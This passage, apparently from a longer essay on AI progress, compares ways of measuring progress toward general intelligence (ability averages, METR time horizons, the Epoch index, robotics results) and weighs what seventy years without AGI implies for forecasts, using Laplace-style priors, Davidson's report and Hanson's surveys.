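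The most detailed alternative borrows from human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the term "a constantly moving goalpost" and defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 signatories include Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The paper divides intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

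Nobody seems to have scored older systems this way, but Deep Blue would presumably have scored close to zero, since chess is not on the list. By this standard, general machine intelligence barely improved in the twentieth century and then improved quickly in the 2020s.

The total depends on how one combines the scores for the ten abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent, and notes that a machine with 90% for speed and 0% for memory would still get nine points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another.

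An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the total zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0% despite the large improvement between them. The geometric mean is therefore a poor measure of progress toward general intelligence, though it is a reasonable way to decide whether a machine has reached it. An observer who used it would report no progress until the machine gained the last missing ability, and then a sudden leap.

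The table compares these criteria with some others. Turing's entry refers to his 1950 forecast that judges would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

| Criterion | Result so far | Could the gap close? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesler's theorem, taken as a definition | Machines fail by definition | Never |
| Turing's forecast of 1950 | GPT-4.5 met it in 2025 | It has closed |
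| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra | Yes, until the next version |
| Average of ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 57% for GPT-5 | Yes, gradually |
| Geometric mean of the same abilities | 0% for GPT-5 | Yes, but all at once |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No agreed measure | Yes |
| Creating new explanations (Deutsch) | No test | Only with a theory of creativity |

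David Deutsch's criterion is the hardest to apply because he rejects behavioural tests altogether. In his 2012 essay he used the thought experiment of a brain in a vat. A brain temporarily cut off from its senses and muscles would go on thinking and creating explanations without producing any behaviour. Deutsch concluded that general intelligence can't consist only of a relationship between inputs and outputs. A programmer also can't specify the right output in advance, because anyone who could write down the new explanation would already have created it.

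The thought experiment shows that a mind can exist without behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence of a mind. A sleeping chess player can't show any skill either, but we can wake him up and watch him play. Deutsch's second argument is stronger, since it rules out any test with an answer key. But people can often recognise a good answer that nobody could have written down beforehand, as mathematicians do when they check the proof of an open conjecture. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture.

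Deutsch could reply that a proof is not an explanation, or that the creativity came from the people who built the system. Without a theory of how anyone creates knowledge, it is hard to see what output would prove him wrong, so we can't use his criterion to detect progress. We judge that other people can think by what they say and do, even though we have no such theory.

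## Whether the gap holds for other periods, measures and technologies

The gap is a difference between two rates of progress, so its size depends on the years chosen, the measure of machine ability, and the technology used for comparison. People who complain about the gap usually compare general intelligence with computer chips over the decades before 2001, and few comparisons would make AI's progress look worse.

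### Three periods

From 1960 to 1990 the gap was as wide as people say. Computing power per dollar rose about 100,000-fold, while most AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. Chess was one of the few skills that improved steadily enough to plot.

The next two decades are harder to judge. AI programs finally got faster computers, and they became able to read print, take dictation and beat the world chess champion. Some of the progress was abrupt. In March 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert, and the best entry travelled 7.3 miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a course of 132 miles. But the vehicles could only drive, so someone who cared only about general intelligence could still claim, as David Deutsch did in 2012, that there had been no progress.

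The record looks very different after 2012. The best program in the ImageNet image-recognition contest failed on 26% of the photographs in 2011, while the 2015 winner failed on 3.6%. Andrej Karpathy, who tested himself on some of the same pictures, failed on 5.1%. Language models then began to write, converse and program. Chips did not suddenly get better in those years. Even AI chips improved by 49% a year, which is slower than the popular version of Moore's law.

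### Measuring time horizons

The best-known measure of this recent progress comes from METR, a small non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with the one that made Gordon Moore famous. METR's chart plots the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the AI system usually finishes much faster.

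METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Pay professionals to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. Let the AI system try each task six times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

The curve is logistic, like the Elo formula. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, which is roughly what happens, it simplifies to

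chance of success = *h* / (*h* + *t*)

where *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon. A system with a four-hour horizon then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. These are averages over tasks of very uneven difficulty. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

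The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated shorter doubling times for 2024 and 2025 separately. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The newest figure is from November 2026, when METR added much longer tasks. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week.

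| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold | Greenblatt |
| From 2024, larger set of tasks | 89 days | 17-fold | METR |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | Faisal |

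The estimated growth rate therefore depends on the period chosen, even within seven years of data. Over two years, the horizon would grow 11-fold at the slowest of these rates and almost 300-fold at the fastest.

Until the November update, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's collection contained few very long tasks, and that the human times for many of those were guessed, not measured. The best models were also solving nearly everything, so the tests could show a minimum horizon for them but not how far they exceeded it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at recent rates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April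 that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

Longer tasks fix only part of the problem. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks, one of which took human experts almost 24 hours, but objects to using human time as the measure of difficulty. His objection has some force, because people take far longer to multiply two twenty-digit numbers than to see why a joke is funny, yet for most of the history of computing, machines could do only the multiplication. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample, and that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can mark all the answers and mistakes rarely have consequences. METR largely agrees about the tasks, and says its times are closer to those of a new contractor than of an employee who knows the project.

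For the November update, METR tested models on some work that computers can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

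### What happens on real work

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He used figures that Google and OpenAI had published about their own researchers' use of AI. After adjusting in AI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he found that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were more than thirty times as long.

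His figures are good evidence about the level of ability, but progress looks quite different at another success rate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through each month's two results gives these horizons:

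| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These numbers are rough, because each curve is based on only two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the tasks. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have given the agents different work as the models improved. But the calculation suggests how METR and Naam can both be right. Over those seven months, the agents' chances of completing long tasks improved quickly, at a rate not much slower than the one METR found, but the length of task they could do reliably hardly changed. Someone who wanted to hand over work without checking it would have noticed very little progress.

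### The Epoch index and the problem of units

Epoch AI measures capability without using human working time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests by finding the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model that best fit all the known scores. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's own version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025.

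Like an Elo rating, this index has no natural zero, so it has no meaningful doubling time. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. As with chess ratings, progress that is linear in points would be exponential in the other unit, with the time horizon growing sevenfold a year.

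Time horizons double every four months and computing per dollar every twenty, but this does not mean that AI improves five times as fast as chips, because the rate depends on which quantity is measured. If the width of a transistor halves every four years, for example, the number that fit on a square millimetre doubles every two years, although both figures describe the same chips. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of AI progress need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius is always the same change in temperature, and that nobody has such a scale.

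Time horizons measurably fail this requirement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range in about 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent rapid progress in those years may come from the tasks.

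A fairer comparison uses the same unit for both technologies, such as the price of a fixed service. Stanford's AI Index Report for 2025 found that the price of running a language model as good as GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, a factor of about 280. At Epoch's rate for AI chips, the price of computing only about halved over the same period. Most of the difference must have come from smaller models that could do the same job, more efficient software and competition. Some of those models may have been trained on questions similar to those in the test, and making an old ability cheaper is easier than creating a new one. But Moore's law is also largely about making the same thing cheaper, and on this measure AI has improved far faster than chips.

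### How much of the pace was bought

Spending on chips and on AI models has also grown at different rates. Epoch estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On these figures, higher spending accounts for about 54% of the doublings in training compute, compared with the quarter that came from better chips. The remainder may only reflect differences in the models and years that the three estimates cover.

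If budgets had stayed at their 2012 level and only chips had improved, at 49% a year, the largest training run of 2026 would be about 270 times the size of the largest in 2012. Developers passed that size within four years, because training compute was growing 4.4-fold a year. Without the extra money, the models of 2026 would be trained with about as much computing as AlphaGo's generation, although they would use it more efficiently.

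The chip industry also needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up its pace, but that increase was spread over more than forty years. AI developers increase the cost of their largest training runs 2.4-fold a year, or 18-fold in 3.3 years. They cannot do so for long, because if the largest run cost $100 million in 2024, the largest in 2034 would cost more than $600 billion at that rate.

These calculations measure the growth of an input, so they don't show how much slower AI would have progressed with less money. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suspect that the more interesting question is whether the recent acceleration reflects a different kind of progress or just more spending. They doubt that benchmark curves can answer it.

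The newest dispute about spending concerns Anthropic, where METR researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and they attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it.

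Both can be partly right, since a company can also hire more staff and buy more data and computing for experiments. But outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR gave two reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like an acceleration.

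### Steady growth against a human threshold

People usually judge machines by whether they can do a particular job as well as a person, which makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose a machine's time horizon starts at 3.5 seconds and quadruples every year. The simplified formula for METR's curve gives its success rate on tasks that take a person an hour.

| Year | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
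|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 seconds | 0.1% |
| 1 | 14 seconds | 0.4% |
| 2 | 56 seconds | 1.5% |
| 3 | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 5 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 6 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 7 | 16 hours | 94% |

The machine improves by the same factor every year, but its score rises by only 6 points in the first three years and by 74 in the next three. An employer who needs a success rate of 80% would find the machine useless until year 6. Someone who watched only the first three years could reasonably say that progress had stalled. A flat record on human tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI wasn't improving steadily in the 1970s, though the example doesn't prove that it was.

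Real jobs require many skills, and machines pass the human level in each at a different time. In 1998 Moravec compared the progress of machines to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. The water had begun to cover the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memorisation half a century earlier, and was just reaching the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the high peaks of locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another fifty years.

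In this picture, the water can rise at a constant rate while the amount of dry land shrinks in jumps, because the water covers a plain almost at once but takes years to rise up a cliff. Moravec's map was not entirely accurate, since language models learned to hold a friendly conversation, which is at least part of social interaction, before robots could reliably clear a table. The map also gives each skill a single height for all machines, but the height depends on the method. Translation was a high peak for programs that followed hand-written rules, but it was much lower for networks that learned from text.

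### Airliners and fusion power

Some technologies improved more slowly than AI did, even in the 1970s. A Boeing 787 cruises no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that airlines never replaced it. If people had compared AI with airliner speed instead of computing hardware, AI would have seemed to improve quickly, because chess programs got better every year and aircraft didn't.

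Airliners did improve in other ways. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the fuel new jets burn fell by 1.3% a year between 1968 and 2014, or about 45% in total. Whether aviation stagnated therefore depends on the measure, and the same is true of AI. Speed is also a biased comparison, because people mention it only after it stalled. A fairer standard is the few per cent a year by which most ordinary technologies improve.

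Fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, is a closer parallel. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades, a forecast much like Herbert Simon's. No fusion plant sells electricity yet. But physicists measure progress by the triple product, which is the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and the time it holds its heat, and this doubled about every 1.8 years from around 1970 to the late 1990s. Fusion therefore improved about as fast as chips during decades when it produced no useful power.

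The reason is that a power station has to pass a threshold. In 1997 the European reactor JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power but needed 24 megawatts of heating. In 2022 an American laser experiment got 3.15 megajoules from fuel that had received 2.05, but the lasers had drawn about 300 from the grid. Progress on the triple product also slowed after the 1990s, while researchers waited for larger and more expensive machines. A technology can therefore improve exponentially for decades and still not reach its threshold.

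General intelligence and fusion power were goals that nobody had reached, while chips already worked and were getting cheaper. Much of the contrast comes from comparing a goal with a product, whatever the underlying rates of progress.

### The gap in physical work

The gap is still easy to see in work that people do with their hands. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found signs of slower progress outside software. The time horizon for mathematics contests grew about 50-fold in a year, while Tesla's self-driving system improved only about sixfold in three years.

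Robots have made rapid progress in locomotion, which Moravec had listed among the hardest human abilities for machines to match. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing, and only six finished. The winner took two hours and 40 minutes. A year later the winning robot took about 50 minutes, faster than the human record of about 57 minutes.

Results in homes and factories are less impressive. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid called Neo, at $20,000. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, an employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled it the whole time, and it still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. In Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge, where programs control a simulated robot through 50 household chores, the 2025 winner scored 26%, including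 credit for partly finished chores. The company Figure reported more success with one narrow job at a BMW factory, where its robots loaded over 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the usual way of training humanoids cannot give them skilled hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he writes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, while developers train robots largely on videos, which don't record touch. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways to record them, and nobody has an equivalent for touch. He also describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. The person did still light it, which suggests a limit to his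 argument.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries that robots have too little data to learn from. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have nothing like that much experience. His estimate is consistent with a training set of 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which would take 89,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. Simulation can supply the missing experience for running and jumping, which helps explain the half-marathon. It works much less well for handling objects with fingers, because friction and soft materials are hard to simulate accurately. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful first, so that they can collect data while they work.

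Researchers who train robots on large datasets reply that a robot doesn't have to learn everything from its own experience. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented a model called π0.5 that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. It had learned from only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household work, along with data from other robots and the web. Another company, Generalist, reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects and was adding 10,000 a week. It found that its models improved predictably with more data, as language models do. In April 2026 it reported that a newer model succeeded 99% of the time on a set of tasks, compared with 64% for earlier models.

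These results are promising, but the companies chose the tasks and reported their own scores. Generalist's collection amounts to about 31 years of experience. At 10,000 hours a week, the company would need another 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure, or less than eleven years if that rate doubled every year. The figure is also a doubtful target, because an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects don't contain the same amount of information.

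Part of this gap has little to do with intelligence. A robot needs motors, gears and skin-like sensors as well as chips, and its batteries improve far more slowly than chips do. It also has to practise in real time, because a faster processor doesn't speed up physical events such as a glass falling.

The lag counts against general machine intelligence only under some definitions. If the definition requires only the ability to do most intellectual tasks, a machine could meet it without being able to wash dishes.

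## What a long failure to build general intelligence says about when it will come

Researchers have spent seventy years trying to build a general intelligence, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Some people treat the long wait as a reason to expect a longer one. The simplest version of this inference is based only on the number of failures, not on anything about the machines.

### Counting failed years

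The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the last *n* days. His answer was (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By the same rule, if *n* attempts have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, then after seventy years of failure to build general intelligence, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72.

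In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson showed that this rule is far too optimistic about research projects. With *n* = 0, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. If each month counts as an attempt instead of each year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%.

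Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's 50% with a chance *p* for the first year, which he estimated from comparable projects. After *n* failures, the chance that the next year succeeds is

1 / (*n* + 1/*p*)

One way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to treat every year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Each year without AGI makes it more likely that this chance is small. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

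His central estimate for *p* was 1/300. After seventy failures, the chance for the next year is then 1/(70 + 300), or 1/370. To miss AGI for ten more years, researchers would have to fail ten times in a row, and the chance of that is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or 2.6%. In general, the chance of success within the next *m* attempts is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1).

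In 1956 the same formula would have given 10/309, or 3.2%, for the first ten years. Seventy years of failure have lowered the estimate by less than a fifth. The table shows how this depends on *p*.

| Chance for the first year (*p*) | Chance for the first ten years, in 1956 | Chance for the next ten years, after seventy failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
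| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The long failure to build AGI greatly changes the estimate of when it will arrive only for someone who started out very optimistic. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from the first seventy years without it. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must base most of that pessimism on something other than the record of failure.

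That makes the choice of *p* matter a lot, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, taking a median of 75 years. The list left out fields that are still trying, such as fusion power, so he adjusted for this. He also noted that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, though he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. From these and two other comparisons, he settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, but he called all of the arguments fairly weak.

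### Counting researchers and computing power instead

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so calendar years are a poor measure of effort. Davidson also tried counting one attempt for each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He assumed that this total grows by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. At those rates, a year of AI research includes about as many attempts as 2.5 years of ordinary research.

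The seventy years to 2026 then count as 174 ordinary years of failure, and the next ten as 25 more attempts. With *p* still at 1/300, the chance of success within ten years is

25 / (174 + 25 + 299) = 5.0%

The estimate nearly doubles even though the numbers of past failures and future attempts have grown by the same factor. The denominator grows much less than the numerator because most of it comes from *p*, which hasn't changed.

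For computing power, an attempt is a 1% increase in the computing used to develop the largest AI system so far. To compare this with research effort, Davidson assumed that doubling the total research effort is worth about five doublings of computing. At 4.3% a year, research effort doubles every 16.5 years, so one doubling of computing counts as 3.3 ordinary years. On his figures, computing doubled nearly 59 times between 1956 and 2020. If it has since grown 4.4-fold a year, its average rate since 2010, and does so for another ten years, the results are these:

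| What counts as an attempt | Failures so far, in ordinary years | Attempts in the next ten years, in ordinary years | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| A 1% rise in total research effort | 174 | 25 | 5.0% |
| A 1% rise in the largest system's computing | 235 | 70 | 12% |

The last row is probably too high, because developers can't keep raising their spending at that rate for ten years. Davidson's own estimates for 2020 to 2036 were 4%, 8% and 15%. After combining many versions of the model, including some in which AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%.

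Counting by computing power also gives the earlier decades less weight. By Hans Moravec's figures, typical AI computers became about ten times faster between 1960 and 1990. That is a little over three doublings, so those thirty years would count as about eleven ordinary years of failure. If computing power is the right measure, this period, when the gap was widest, provides very little evidence about how hard AGI is.

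The formula leaves out evidence of how close machines are to AGI, which Davidson acknowledged as a weakness. In 2021 he thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. With the systems of 2026, the same omission could easily make the estimates too low.

The formula also treats AGI as a single achievement. When Davidson assumed instead that it requires several separate achievements, but kept the same overall chance of success within the first hundred years, his estimate rose from 4% to between 5 and 7%. Early success is very unlikely if all of them are required, so more of the probability falls in later decades.

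### Why the stall before 1990 says so little

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first. The following example uses invented numbers to apply this rule to the decades before 1990. Suppose someone starts out thinking that three explanations are equally likely:

| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance of no AGI by 1990 if it is true | Probability after seeing no AGI by 1990 |
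|---|---|---|---|
| AGI needs ideas that are at least a century away | 33.3% | 99.9% | 45.6% |
| AGI needs computing power that arrives in the 2030s | 33.3% | 99% | 45.2% |
| The computers of the 1970s were powerful enough | 33.3% | 20% | 9.1% |

The last column multiplies each starting probability by the chance of failure under that explanation, then scales the results to add up to 100%. The failure counts heavily against the third explanation, which is close to what the optimists of the 1960s believed. It barely changes the relative odds of the first two, because failure was nearly certain under both. The stall therefore doesn't show that AGI is a century away, since a shortage of computing power would have looked the same.

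The record since computers became powerful is more informative. If the rapid progress since 2012 was twice as likely under the second explanation as under the first, the second is now about twice as probable. David Deutsch would reject that factor of two because he doesn't count better performance as progress towards general intelligence.

The same reasoning could later support the pessimists. If AGI only needs enough computing power, it should arrive as the largest systems reach the required amount, so ten more years of failure would be much stronger evidence for their view than ten years of failure in the 1970s was.

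### How far researchers thought they had come

Robin Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, attended a conference on reasoning with probabilities in 2012. He asked people with twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in that time. Hanson reports in *AI Progress Estimate* that they answered about 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. His own guess was the same.

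A field that covers a share *f* of the distance in twenty years needs 20/*f* years in total at the same pace. At 5% that is 400 years, with 380 remaining, and at 10% it is 200 years, with 180 remaining. Hanson concluded that "we probably have at least a century to go", and perhaps many centuries.

Hanson kept asking people until 2017, and their answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, and Claire Cardie said 20% for language. Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robots that grasp objects, though he saw acceleration. Boi Faltings said that programs for satisfying many constraints at once, as in timetabling, had passed human ability twenty years earlier. Hanson told people to judge their field as it was defined at the start of the period, so that they couldn't redefine it around whatever had worked.

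In a larger survey in 2016, machine-learning researchers answered much the same question, but about the time since they had entered the field. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied Hanson's calculation to both sets of answers.

| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 to human-level ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's acquaintances | about 15 | 372 |
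| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |

People who had worked in AI longer gave answers that implied later dates. AI Impacts suggested that newcomers may overrate recent results, or that most of the progress may have been recent, in which case veterans were averaging it with slower decades. The second explanation is consistent with the 2016 finding that 67% of respondents thought progress was accelerating.

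Hanson's smaller sample also showed some signs of acceleration. The summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one person who had noticed it, but the table below lists four.

Researchers also gave much earlier dates when asked directly. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that they expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years but reported that most fields had covered only 5 or 10% of the distance in the last twenty. One possible explanation she gave was that few people had answered the question about progress, so the answers may have come from unusually slow fields or from researchers who were hard to impress.

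A more basic problem with Hanson's calculation is that it assumes ability grows linearly, while the inputs to AI research grow exponentially. A quantity that doubles every two years and is now at a thousandth of its target will reach it in twenty years, but by Hanson's method it would take about 20,000 more years.

His method also assumes that past conditions will continue, including the rapid improvement of computers. If computing power doubled every two years for 372 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^56, which is physically absurd. So either progress in computing would have to slow a lot, or human-level AI needs far less computing power than that. Someone who thinks the missing ingredient is knowledge or ideas can ignore this objection, and Hanson had argued in 1998 that many AI researchers worked on problems of that kind.

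Some of the implied dates now look too late. Cardie's 2013 answer of 20% implies human-level language in 2093, and Henry Kautz's 2016 answer of 10% implies 2196, though he had noticed acceleration. Language models already match people at many of the tasks the field studied. Dollar's low figure for grasping looks more reasonable, since robots still handle objects slowly.

### The hill and the sky

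Hubert Dreyfus objected to any attempt to measure the distance to general intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he traced the objection to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who noticed in the 1960s that people who call something a first step assume a successful last step will follow. Someone who climbs a hill can't assume that climbing further will get them to the sky. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe that AI was even possible, and if it is not, no research can have brought us closer to it.

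This is a good objection to inferring from a chess program that general intelligence is near. It applies equally to Hanson's survey, because someone who says that their field has come 5% of the way is also assuming that the field's current path leads to general intelligence. Pointing out the fallacy therefore removes a reason to expect AGI soon, but it is not evidence for long timelines or for any particular date.

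A critic who argues that AGI is far off also has to say what the obstacle is. According to Mitchell, Dreyfus thought it had always been common sense. That was a good diagnosis of the expert systems of the 1980s, but language models have since learned a lot of common sense from text. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether larger networks and more data would be enough for understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing.

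Dreyfus also believed that human intelligence depends on having a body, and robots' slow progress in household work fits that view better. But his comparison with the hill works best for isolated successes such as Deep Blue. When one method keeps improving at languages, mathematics and programming as developers scale it up, its past progress is a better guide to the future, although the method could still meet an obstacle that nobody has noticed.

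### What failed predictions can show

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The expected date kept getting later as time passed, which suggests that people were not basing it on evidence. Twenty years is soon enough to matter to the forecaster, but far enough away that few people will remember the prediction.

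Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from everyone else's. Katja Grace later discovered that this finding, which people often repeat, came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

Predictions about narrower technology fail too. Mitchell quotes a 2015 *Guardian* headline predicting that people would become "permanent backseat" drivers from 2020, and Elon Musk's 2019 promise that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. She also quotes Shane Legg's 2008 prediction that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Now that the mid-2020s have arrived, whether he was wrong depends partly on how "human level" is defined.

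These failures are good evidence that experts who confidently predict a date for AGI can be badly wrong, but much weaker evidence that AGI is far away. Suppose someone had announced every year since 1956 that AGI was twenty years off, and it then arrived in 2036. The first sixty announcements would have been wrong, and the sixty-first, made in 2016, would have been right. By 2016, the dates in the first forty would already have passed. A critic who cited those forty failures that year would have been right that the forecaster had a bad record, but wrong to conclude that the newest forecast was false.

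The record of failed predictions is also one-sided, because until AGI exists, the only dates that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. A prediction that AGI would come by 1985 could be proved wrong in 1985, but a prediction that it will take at least 200 years can be proved wrong only if AGI arrives sooner.

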